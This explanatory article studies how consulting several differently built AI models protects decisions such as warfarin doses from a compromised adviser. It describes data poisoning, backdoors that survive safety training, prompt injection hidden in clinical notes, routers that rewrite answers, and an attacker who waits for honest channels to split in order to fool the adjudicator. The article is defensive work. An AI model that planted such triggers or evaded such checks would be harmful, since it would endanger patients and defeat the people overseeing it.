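# Using independent models and sources to protect decisions from a compromised AI adviser

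## What is being protected, and what does redundancy at the decision point add?

Doctors, military planners and automated software agents increasingly base decisions on advice from AI systems. That advice can be wrong by accident, or because somebody tampered with the model, its training data, the documents it reads or the software that delivers its answer. One defence against tampering is redundancy at the decision point, which means that the decision-maker consults several models or sources, built in different ways, and compares their answers before acting. This protects the decision, such as a drug dose or a choice of target, but does not repair the model, which may stay compromised for as long as it is in use.

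The blood thinner warfarin is a good running example because researchers have built AI tools to set its dose and have also attacked such tools. Warfarin has a narrow safe range. Too much leads to bleeding and too little to clotting, so doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a ratio that measures how long the blood takes to clot. Most patients should stay between 2 and 3. Newer drugs have replaced warfarin for many patients, but the systematic review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* describes it as still essential for people with mechanical heart valves or impaired kidneys and in places with few resources. According to the review, traditional dosing brings only 55 to 65% of patients into the safe range.

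*AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on dosing software used at two hospitals in Changsha, China. The software reminds patients to test their blood, assesses the result and recommends an adjusted dose. A physician reviews the recommendation before deciding on the prescription. Among matched patients, those using the software spent a median of 81.3% of the time in the target range, compared with 48.7% for those receiving ordinary care. Patients chose their own group, and the software group also received reminders and scheduled follow-up, so the difference cannot be attributed to the dosing model alone.

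A clinic might instead use a more general assistant built on a large language model. The doctor enters the patient's latest INR, age, weight and other drugs. The assistant looks up the current dosing guideline and returns a weekly dose in milligrams with a short reason. The doctor then signs the prescription or changes it.

### What poisoned data can do to a dose

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used real patient records to show how far tampering with training data can move a warfarin dose. They took 1,400 records from a dataset of about 5,700 patients and trained linear regression models, which predict the dose as a weighted sum of patient characteristics. They then added planted records, using an optimisation procedure that adjusted each one step by step in the direction that most increased the retrained model's error.

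When planted records made up 20% of the training set, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients under LASSO regression and by at least 151% under ridge regression. For a tenth of the patients, the change was at least 359% under LASSO and 460% under ridge. The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles, so they are minimum changes for the stated share of patients. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139% would take it to about 72 mg.

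A poisoning rate of 20% is high, and Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely exceeded it because an attacker can usually control only a small part of the data. At 8%, the predicted dose still changed by 75% for half of the patients. The attacker in these runs knew the training data and the model, but the same attack prepared on substitute data did at least as much damage on the warfarin records.

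Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested what a single contributor could do. The warfarin dataset came from 59 contributors, who supplied about 1.7% each on average, so the researchers added 2% of planted records. They assumed the attacker had no knowledge of the model. The median error across seven kinds of model rose by 29%, and the share of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct dose) fell by about 21%. In practice, an error of this size may be more worrying than a larger one, because a pharmacist would probably query a dose that had more than doubled.

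### The path of a recommendation

A language-model assistant has more points of attack than a regression formula. Its recommendation depends on training data, weights, retrieved documents, the prompt and the delivery software, and an attacker can tamper with any of them.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data or reference sources to change what a model says. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence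 Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, however large the dataset.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Few clinics train a language model from scratch, and many would instead download an open one and adapt it. Goh and colleagues describe how an attacker who edits the weights before the download can insert false facts without changing the model's benchmark scores. An attacker can also use poisoned training data or altered weights to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase in the patient's notes. Goh and colleagues cite research at the AI company Anthropic which found that backdoors can survive the main methods of safety training.

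When the assistant looks up the guideline, it reads text that other people wrote, which may contain a false dosing table. The text may also contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction that the model follows when it reads the text. For instance, an imported clinical note could include a hidden instruction to double the dose. For tools that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates prompt injection as often more pressing than data poisoning.

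The doctor's question rarely goes straight to the model either. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) lists components that an attacker could use to change the question on the way, including a malicious browser extension and an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before each question). This attacker needs no access to the model. One variant of the attack puts irrelevant text before the question, because models are sensitive to such text.

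The answer passes through delivery software on its way back. Many applications reach their model through a router, an intermediary that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so the receiving program cannot tell the provider's answer from a substitute. An attacker who controls the router could change 30 mg to 80 mg after a sound model has produced its answer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in actual use. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) points out that defences against prompt injection miss this tampering because they assume that the text they inspect came from the model.

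The model, its training data, the sources it reads and the software that delivers its answer together make up one decision-support channel. The channel is compromised if an attacker can steer its advice, either always or only in cases the attacker chooses. The definition must cover every stage because the doctor sees only a dose and a reason, and cannot tell from them whether someone interfered or at which stage.

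### Copies and channels built differently

A cheap way to double-check the dose would be to run the same assistant twice. Running identical components and comparing their outputs is an established design. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, gives the example of Tesla's driver-assistance computer, in which two AI chips must agree on what the car does. This helps when one chip breaks or someone has tampered with one machine, since the other still computes the right result. It does not protect against poisoned training data, because both copies contain the same weights and would recommend the same wrong dose. Their agreement could also make the doctor more confident in that dose. CSIRO also recommends the pattern for AI components that may make unethical decisions, but a second copy repeats any flaw in the shared model.

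This is a common-mode failure, where one cause makes several channels fail together. The usual remedy is heterogeneous redundancy, in which several channels do the same job but are built differently, so that one fault or attack is unlikely to affect them all. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker* describes a version that uses different models, with a development cost proportional to the number of models. The clinic might combine its language-model assistant with a dosing model that another group trained on other patients, and with a published dosing formula that runs on the hospital's own computer.

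Channels that look different can still share a component that an attacker can corrupt. A small test of this comes from Müller and colleagues, who trained seven kinds of model on the same poisoned records. The error grew by 15 to 32% in six of them. It held steady only for Huber regression, a method that limits the influence of outlying records. Jagielski and colleagues had already found that this method gave no consistent protection against their own, more carefully optimised attack. Varying the algorithm alone was therefore a weak safeguard. Three models from three companies could likewise fail together if they all read one guideline page or all answer through one router.

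### Why defend at the decision point

The decision point is the step at which advice becomes an action or a commitment. In the clinic, this is when the doctor signs the prescription. Every attack described above has to get past this step to hurt the patient, and each one shows up here as a wrong dose. Comparing channels at this step can catch the wrong dose before the patient takes any of it, without anyone needing to know whether it came from poisoned records, a hidden instruction or a dishonest router. The next blood test still offers some protection, but by then the wrong dose has had time to act.

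Prevention and detection act before the decision point, and most methods cover only one part of the path to it. Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM defence repeatedly refits the model to the records it predicts best, which brought the error back to within 1% of a clean model's. TRIM needs an estimate of how many records the attacker planted. Müller and colleagues showed that too low an estimate leaves poisoned records in and too high an estimate removes good ones, and their improved version searches for the number. Neither version would detect a router that rewrites the model's answer. *Rewriting the Response Path* proposes that the model's provider sign its output, which would expose the rewriting, but a poisoned model's output would also carry a valid signature.

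Goh and colleagues warn that standard tests of a finished model can fail to distinguish a compromised model from a sound one. Based on expert judgement rather than recorded incidents, Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning of AI systems in health care would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under that uncertainty.

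A human at the decision point is not a second channel. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that military systems that rank targets and courses of action "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Officers under time pressure can hardly verify the ranking on their own. A doctor who has only the assistant's figure is in a similar position, and a separately obtained figure gives the doctor something to check it against.

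Redundancy adds security risks as well as the price of more models. Each added channel that receives the patient's data is another place the data can leak from and another system an attacker can enter. Redundancy also doesn't remove a compromised channel, which stays in place for the next patient unless somebody investigates why the channels disagreed.

### Outvoting a bad answer or withholding the decision

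The adjudicator is the rule, program, model or person that turns several recommendations into one decision. Suppose three channels recommend 30, 32 and 72 mg a week. An adjudicator that takes the middle value prescribes 32 mg, and the patient gets a reasonable dose even though one channel is compromised. This is called masking, which means outvoting a bad channel so that the right decision still goes through. The adjudicator could instead escalate, which means withholding the decision when channels disagree and passing the case to a further check, such as the hospital pharmacist. CSIRO's multi-model pattern allows for both. Its options include taking a majority vote, accepting only matching results, and asking a person to review the results.

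Masking requires enough reliable channels to outvote the bad one. Escalation can work with two, because a disagreement such as 30 mg versus 72 mg is reason enough to stop. But escalation takes staff time and delays treatment, and an attacker who controls one channel can trigger it at will.

Escalation also requires a definition of disagreement, which is hard to set for a quantity such as a dose. The newer of the two models that Li and colleagues tested came within 20% of the physician's actual dose in 80.3% of cases, so even an uncompromised model differs by more than that about one time in five. A clinic that escalated every difference of more than 20% would probably send the pharmacist many harmless cases. A wider tolerance would let an attacker change the dose more without triggering escalation.

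Abtahi and colleagues propose a medical form of escalation called MEDLEY, in which models of different designs and from different vendors run side by side and staff review their disagreements. To limit false alarms, a hospital would first record how often the models disagree in normal operation, then watch for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise within one group of patients. The system is therefore better suited to detecting an attack over many cases than to stopping a single wrong dose. They describe these configurations as theoretical and unvalidated, and have not assessed how much computing power they would need or how many alerts they would produce.

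### Random faults and attackers who choose their moment

Random faults occur regardless of their consequences. If a dosing model goes badly wrong in 2% of cases at random, a trial on a few thousand past patients will show roughly that rate, and if the other channels err independently, they will usually be right when the model fails. An attacker can choose which cases go wrong. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish attacks that spoil predictions indiscriminately from attacks that cause specific errors and leave other predictions intact. Their warfarin experiment was indiscriminate, and a clinic would probably soon notice if half its patients' doses changed so drastically. But a backdoor that raised the dose only for patients who also take the heart drug amiodarone would barely affect the model's average accuracy. Hershkovitz describes the same problem in national security as dormant poisoning,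 which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it.

A good record is therefore weaker evidence that no one has tampered with the assistant than that it has few accidental faults. If the assistant has agreed with the other channels on a thousand patients, the clinic has learned a fair amount about its accidental errors, but almost nothing about whether an attacker has planted a trigger that none of those patients had.

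An attacker who can see or predict the other channels' advice can also wait for a patient on whom the sound channels disagree. Suppose they recommend 30 mg and 40 mg, and 30 mg is correct. The compromised channel only has to recommend 42 mg to make the middle value 40 mg, and no answer is far from the others. The harm an attacker can do this way depends on the number of channels and on how often the sound ones are wrong about the same patient.

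## What did engineers learn from building redundant systems?

In the 1970s, software engineers began to study how often separate channels fail on the same case. Hardware designers already ran three copies of a component and took the majority result, which protects against worn-out parts but not against a programming mistake present in every copy. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as the software equivalent. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on the same input, and a voter selects the majority output.

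The method rests on the conjecture that people who work separately will rarely make mistakes that show up on the same input. If their failures are independent, three programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would all fail together once in a billion, and at least two would fail together about three times in a million. Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had skipped formal testing could both save money and raise reliability. Another proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

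Engineers soon put pairs of programs into service. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals and points around Gothenburg. If the A310's programs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew flew on with backup procedures. In Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

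### Testing the conjecture

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference book. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

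Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 joint failures. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

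Some programs failed on every input where another program failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Two independent programs with the same failure rates would most likely never have failed on the same input.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the specification required programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student computed the angle between the points and tested whether it was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

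Voting still helped, although far less than expected in theory. Knight and Leveson later reported average failure rates of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If the failures had been independent, a majority vote of three would have failed on about one in a million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times.

### The dispute over the result

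Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the finding. Most of what follows comes from Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), which quotes the critics at length but is one side's account. The critics said the experiment used classroom programmers, a casual development process and too few acceptance tests, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams produced six programs, and the critics found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

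Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is how often the programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the code that happened to affect the same inputs. The UCLA group had published fault counts but no failure rates, so nobody could test whether its programs failed independently. Similarly, two dosing models may go wrong on the same patients even if a clinic examines them and finds different weaknesses in each.

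A replication led by NASA is stronger evidence than either side's arguments. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and a team that included one of the critics ran them on 921,000 inputs. Like the original experiment, the replication rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, so careless students are an unlikely explanation for the original result. Voting again reduced failures, from an average rate of 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for a majority of three.

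The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority of programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system delivers a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that delivering no result is also a failure. That is reasonable for software that has to keep an aircraft under control, but a clinic can wait. Three different wrong doses would send the case to the pharmacist, whereas two matching wrong doses could reach the patient. Failure rates from these experiments therefore probably overstate the danger for a system that can refer disagreements to a person.

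### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would get x wrong. If a project picks two programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

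P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate of one program and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between inputs. Independence would give p² alone. Since a variance is never negative, programs written in this way can't do better than independence, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose, for example, that a clinic has 1,000 warfarin patients and every dosing program gets the dose right for 900 of them. The other 100 take several interacting drugs, and each program has a 30% chance of getting the dose wrong for any one of them. A single program then gives 30 wrong doses, a failure rate of 3%. If failures were independent, two programs would both be wrong for 3% of 3% of patients, or about one person. Instead, they would both be wrong for 9, because all the errors fall among the same 100 people.

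The table gives the number of wrong doses per 1,000 patients under majority voting, on the cautious assumption that the vote fails whenever most of the programs fail. The second row shows the results if the hard patients are even harder.

| Chance that a program is wrong about a hard patient | One program | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of three, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
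| 30% | 30 | 22 | 16 | 3 |
| 60% | 60 | 65 | 68 | 10 |

In the first row, voting helps, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently. In the second row, voting does harm, because most programs are wrong about a typical hard patient and outvote the few that are right. Adding more programs makes this worse, raising the total towards 100, the number of hard patients. A clinic that knew only its programs' average failure rates could not tell which row described it. It would have to test the programs on the same patients and count how often they were wrong together.

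### Choosing differences on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same pool of habits and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

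P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. It can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the clinic, suppose that one method struggles with 100 patients who take interacting drugs, and another with 100 patients who have failing kidneys. Each program gets 30% of its own hard patients wrong. If no patient belongs to both groups, the two programs are never wrong together. If 50 patients belong to both, the programs are wrong together about 4 or 5 times in 1,000. That is half the rate for two programs of the same kind, but about five times the rate for independent ones. To do as well as it would with independent programs, the clinic would need methods whose hard groups share at most 10 patients.

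A better target than independence is therefore a set of versions in which each one fails only where others succeed, which Zavala and Huhns (2008) describe as the ideal. If three modules are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. The majority would always be right if no two modules ever failed on the same case, but would be right only 90% of the time if all three always failed together.

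This result gives engineers a reason to choose channels with different weaknesses rather than assume that separate teams' channels will differ in this way. Knight and Leveson made a similar suggestion at the end of their paper. They noted that hardware designers study how components can fail together and change the design to prevent it, and thought software might need equivalent techniques.

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. The Eckhardt–Lee result also applies to these experiments. Ten programs from the same language model have, in effect, one author, and models from different companies make some of the same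 mistakes. Researchers have also used language models to produce variants of a program, with a formal proof that each does the same as the original. Such variants can guard against compiler faults or attacks on one version's memory, but they repeat any error in the original program's logic.

### When two faulty sensors outvoted a good one

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand, and flight 888T was a check of its systems before its return. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces long extracts from the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator.

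The A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall and no longer hold the aircraft up, so the flight computers normally stop the pilots from exceeding a limit. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two of the BEA's investigators, explains that water got inside two of the sensors and froze during the cruise. Those two stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal readings for that stage of the flight.

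The monitoring system gave no warning, because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same time and value. The A320's computers reject a sensor that differs markedly from the other two. Once the aircraft slowed and its true angle of attack rose, the sensor that differed was the only one with a correct reading.

The crew then tested the stall protection. Airbus's manual places this check at about 14,000 feet, but they attempted it at about 3,000 feet, without training for such flights. They let the speed fall and waited for the computers to correct it, but the frozen readings prevented this. At 99 knots the stall warning sounded. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it came from the third sensor, so the correct reading did reach the pilots by another route, but very late. By then the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the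 nose down, the control system switched to a mode without automatic trim, and he lost control. The recordings stop 62 seconds after the first warning.

The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised test, when the blocked sensors had disabled the protection. The vote was one of several causes, and the crew would have had far more room to recover at the prescribed height. But the three sensors also offered less redundancy than their number suggests. They were all vulnerable to water, so a single careless rinse was enough to give the faulty ones a majority in the vote.

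Another comparison on board did pick up the problem. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight in two ways, one based on the angle of attack and the other on the take-off weight minus the fuel burnt. The second estimate didn't depend on the frozen sensors, so the two diverged. A cockpit display then showed a message to check the weight, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

### Requiring two kinds of evidence

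*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two different sources of information must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States retaliates against a nuclear attack. The sources are mainly infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars, which detect the missile itself. Glare from the sun may resemble exhaust in satellite data, but it doesn't produce the radar track of a missile. A second satellite of the same design would be a weaker check than radar, because the same glare or software fault could cause errors in both satellites.

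The rule uses redundancy to block action unless the satellites and radars both indicate a launch, so there is no majority vote for a faulty pair to win. This suits a decision in which acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic. But requiring agreement also makes missed attacks more likely, and an attacker could prevent retaliation by blinding only one kind of sensor.

Waiting for confirmation also takes time. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a US Strategic Command document from 2011, which newer instructions may have replaced. The document sets a looser standard for short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, which arrive so quickly that commanders accept more false reports to get faster ones. Hayes also points out that the same satellites and ground stations serve both warning systems, so a single fault or cyberattack could affect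 both.

Two kinds of sensor are of little use as a check on each other if software merges their readings before anyone compares them. Richter and Tom discuss Chinese research on systems that combine data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into a single assessment of whether a missile is coming. Combining the data can make the assessment more accurate and keep the system working when one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the assessment may be unable to tell whether both kinds of sensor detected the missile. Richter and Tom infer that China probably lacks a strict two-sensor rule, but they stress that outsiders can't be confident of this. A medical assistant that combined the output of two dosing tools into one recommendation would create the same problem for a doctor, who wouldn't learn if the tools had disagreed.

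### Redundancy designed for attackers

N-version programming was a response to accidental mistakes, whereas the Chinese engineer Wu Jiangxing designed dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to deal with deliberate attacks. The system keeps a pool of executors that do the same job with different software or hardware. For each task, a scheduler picks a few of them and gives each the same input. An arbiter compares their outputs and normally passes on the majority result. If one executor's output differs from the majority, a feedback controller takes it out of service, cleans or replaces it, and signals the scheduler to bring in another.

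This design differs from ordinary voting because its set of executors changes. An attacker may spend weeks finding a way into one set and then face a different one on the day of the attack. Operators already run domain name servers and web servers built on this principle.

In 2024 researchers applied the architecture to neural networks, using differently built models as the executors. They tested it on tasks that included image classification, sentiment analysis and object detection. The attacks included poisoned training data, backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a model. The researchers reported that the system gave better protection than existing defences. They also set it as a challenge in an international hacking contest.

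These gains depend on the attacked models giving different outputs from the others. Wu begins the case for the architecture by observing that people who do the same task independently rarely make the same mistake at the same time. N-version programming rests on a similar conjecture, which failed when Knight and Leveson tested it and when NASA did. The assumption is even less safe for models that learn from shared data, like those that Müller and colleagues trained on the same poisoned records.

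A small calculation shows how much rotation helps. Suppose a pool of nine dosing models includes three that inherited the same backdoor from one base model. The scheduler draws three models at random for each patient, so there are 84 possible panels. The outcomes for a patient whose notes contain the trigger are as follows.

| Backdoored models on the panel | Number of panels | Result of a majority vote |
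|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Correct dose |
| One | 45 | Correct dose, with a visible disagreement |
| Two | 18 | Wrong dose, with a visible disagreement |
| Three | 1 | Wrong dose, with no disagreement |

This assumes that the six sound models get the patient right. The wrong dose then wins on 19 of the 84 panels, or about 23% of the time. A fixed panel with two backdoored members would give the wrong dose every time, so rotation helps a clinic that started with a bad panel but hurts one that started with a good one. An attacker who can try the trigger on three patients has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once if the pool stays the same, but about two-thirds of the failed attempts would leave a disagreement that staff could investigate.

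On the 18 panels with two backdoored models, the feedback controller would take the sound model out of service because it disagrees with the other two. The A320's computers made the same mistake with the working sensor. Removing the sound model would also leave the pool with a larger share of backdoored models for the next patient. A safer controller would treat any disagreement as a reason to examine all three models, though this would mean more work for the staff. An attacker might also target the arbiter, since every answer passes through that single component.

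## How much harm can one compromised channel still do?

As long as most channels are honest, meaning that no attacker is steering them, a compromised channel can win a vote only when an honest one is wrong.

Suppose a doctor must either raise a patient's warfarin dose or leave it unchanged, and only one option is right. Each honest channel picks the right option for 90% of patients, and their errors are independent. The compromised channel always picks the wrong option. These figures are illustrative, but the same steps work with any others.

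### Outvoting the compromised channel

With three honest channels, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly one is wrong. There are three ways for exactly one to be wrong, so the chance of a right decision is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

If an attacker takes over one channel, the other two must both be right to outvote it. The chance of that is 0.9² = 0.81, so the share of wrong decisions rises from 2.8% to 19%.

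With five honest channels, at least three must be right:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991.

If one of the five is compromised, at least three of the other four must be right, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.948. If two are compromised, all three honest channels must be right, and the probability falls to 0.9³ = 0.729. The table extends the calculation to seven channels.

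| Channels voting | None compromised | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 0% | – | – |
| Three | 97.2% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Five | 99.1% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Seven | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.9% | 65.6% |

A panel of three with one compromised member does worse than a single honest channel, which is right 90% of the time. But the doctor doesn't know which channels are honest, and picking one of the three at random would give the right answer only 60% of the time. If each channel independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, a single channel is right for 85.5% of patients, a majority of three for 94.3%, and a majority of five for 97.6%.

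The harm depends heavily on how accurate the honest channels are. If they were each right 99% of the time, a panel of three with one compromised member would still be right 98% of the time. If they were each right only 70% of the time, the panel would be right 49% of the time.

Larger panels help because of a result that *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) traces to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Under his jury theorem, if each voter is independently right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If honest channels are right 90% of the time, the majority of a very large panel would almost certainly be right as long as attackers controlled less than about 44% of it. Above that share, the honest channels that are right make up less than half of the panel.

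A different way of counting wouldn't do much better. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) considers an adversary who can change a fixed number of votes after seeing them all. Among two-option rules that don't favour either option overall, majority voting gives this adversary the fewest chances to change the result. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a rule that uses only the answers, and treats all channels and options alike, can't resist both a corrupted minority and a slight corrupted majority. If three channels answer "raise" and two answer "leave", for example, the count is the same whether the three or the two are honest. To do better, an adjudicator needs more information, such as the reasons behind the answers or prior knowledge of which channel to trust.

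### Requiring agreement before acting

The doctor could instead act only when the channels agree, and send all other cases to the pharmacist. With two channels, one of them compromised, the wrong option goes through only if the honest channel also picks it. That happens for 10% of patients, and the other 90% go to the pharmacist. With three channels that must be unanimous, one of them compromised, the wrong option goes through only if both honest channels pick it. The chance of that is 0.1² = 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if they always err on the same patients.

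The table compares these rules, assuming that honest errors are independent. It also includes a compromise in which the doctor acts if at least four of five channels agree.

| Rule | All honest: right | Wrong | Escalated | One compromised: right | Wrong | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Two must agree | 81% | 1% | 18% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
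| Three must agree | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Four of five must agree | 91.9% | 0.05% | 8.1% | 65.6% | 0.4% | 34% |

Requiring unanimity prevents most of the wrong decisions, but it also lets a channel that always backs the wrong option block every right one. The pharmacist then has to handle nearly every patient, so the clinic loses most of the benefit of the assistant. The clinic would at least learn quickly that something had changed, because escalations would jump from 18% or 27% to 90% or more. If approval takes only four of the five channels, the compromised one can't block every right decision, because the four honest channels can still approve a dose when they all agree.

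### When honest channels make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately built programs don't fail independently, so honest errors will probably overlap somewhat. Let w be the share of patients for whom both honest channels are wrong. Each channel is wrong for 10% of patients, so exactly one is wrong for 2 × (0.1 − w) of them, and both are right for the remaining 0.8 + w.

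| Share of patients for whom both honest channels are wrong (w) | Majority of three, one compromised: right | Three must agree, one compromised: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (errors never overlap) | 80% | 0% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 81% | 1% |
| 5% | 85% | 5% |
| 10% (errors always overlap) | 90% | 10% |

Overlap between the honest channels' mistakes therefore makes a compromised channel succeed less often under majority vote and more often under unanimity, by the same amount. The compromised channel needs only one honest channel to be wrong to win a majority vote, and overlap concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer patients. Unanimity requires both honest channels to be wrong about the same patient, which happens more often when their mistakes overlap.

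This is a poor reason to choose similar channels, because overlap also removes most of a panel's benefit when nobody is attacking it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that voting among perfectly correlated models gives no gain, however many there are. Partial overlap can be even worse. If three honest channels always err in pairs, the majority is wrong for 15% of patients, although each channel is wrong for 10%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) shows that, in general, a majority can be wrong at most twice as often as its average member.

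A clinic that relies on unanimity needs to know its co-failure rate, the share of cases in which every channel is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this rate. Suppose each of three honest channels is wrong for 10% of patients, and each pair is wrong together for 1%. All three could be wrong together for anywhere from 0% to 1% of patients. If a compromised fourth channel joined them and all four had to agree, that percentage would be the rate of wrong decisions. The co-failure rate can be substantial in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models used as judges were all wrong on 5.1% of test items.

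The co-failure rate also sets a ceiling on accuracy because, as Chen points out, a system that picks one of its members' answers can't be right when they are all wrong. With one compromised channel and two independent honest ones, all three are wrong for 1% of patients, so the ceiling is 99%. Majority voting reaches only 81%, because for the other 18% of patients only one honest channel has the right answer, and it is outvoted.

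### An attacker who waits for a split

A channel that backs the wrong option for every patient would soon attract attention, because the two honest channels would outvote it 81% of the time. Its vote matters only when the honest channels split, which happens for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of patients. An attacker who can see or predict the honest channels' advice can attract less attention by backing the wrong option only for those patients and agreeing with the honest channels on the rest.

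The panel is still wrong for 19% of patients, the 18% on whom the honest channels split and the 1% for whom both are wrong. But the compromised channel never loses a vote. Each honest channel is outvoted for 9% of patients, always when it is right. A controller that removes outvoted channels, like the one in Wu Jiangxing's design, would therefore remove an honest one.

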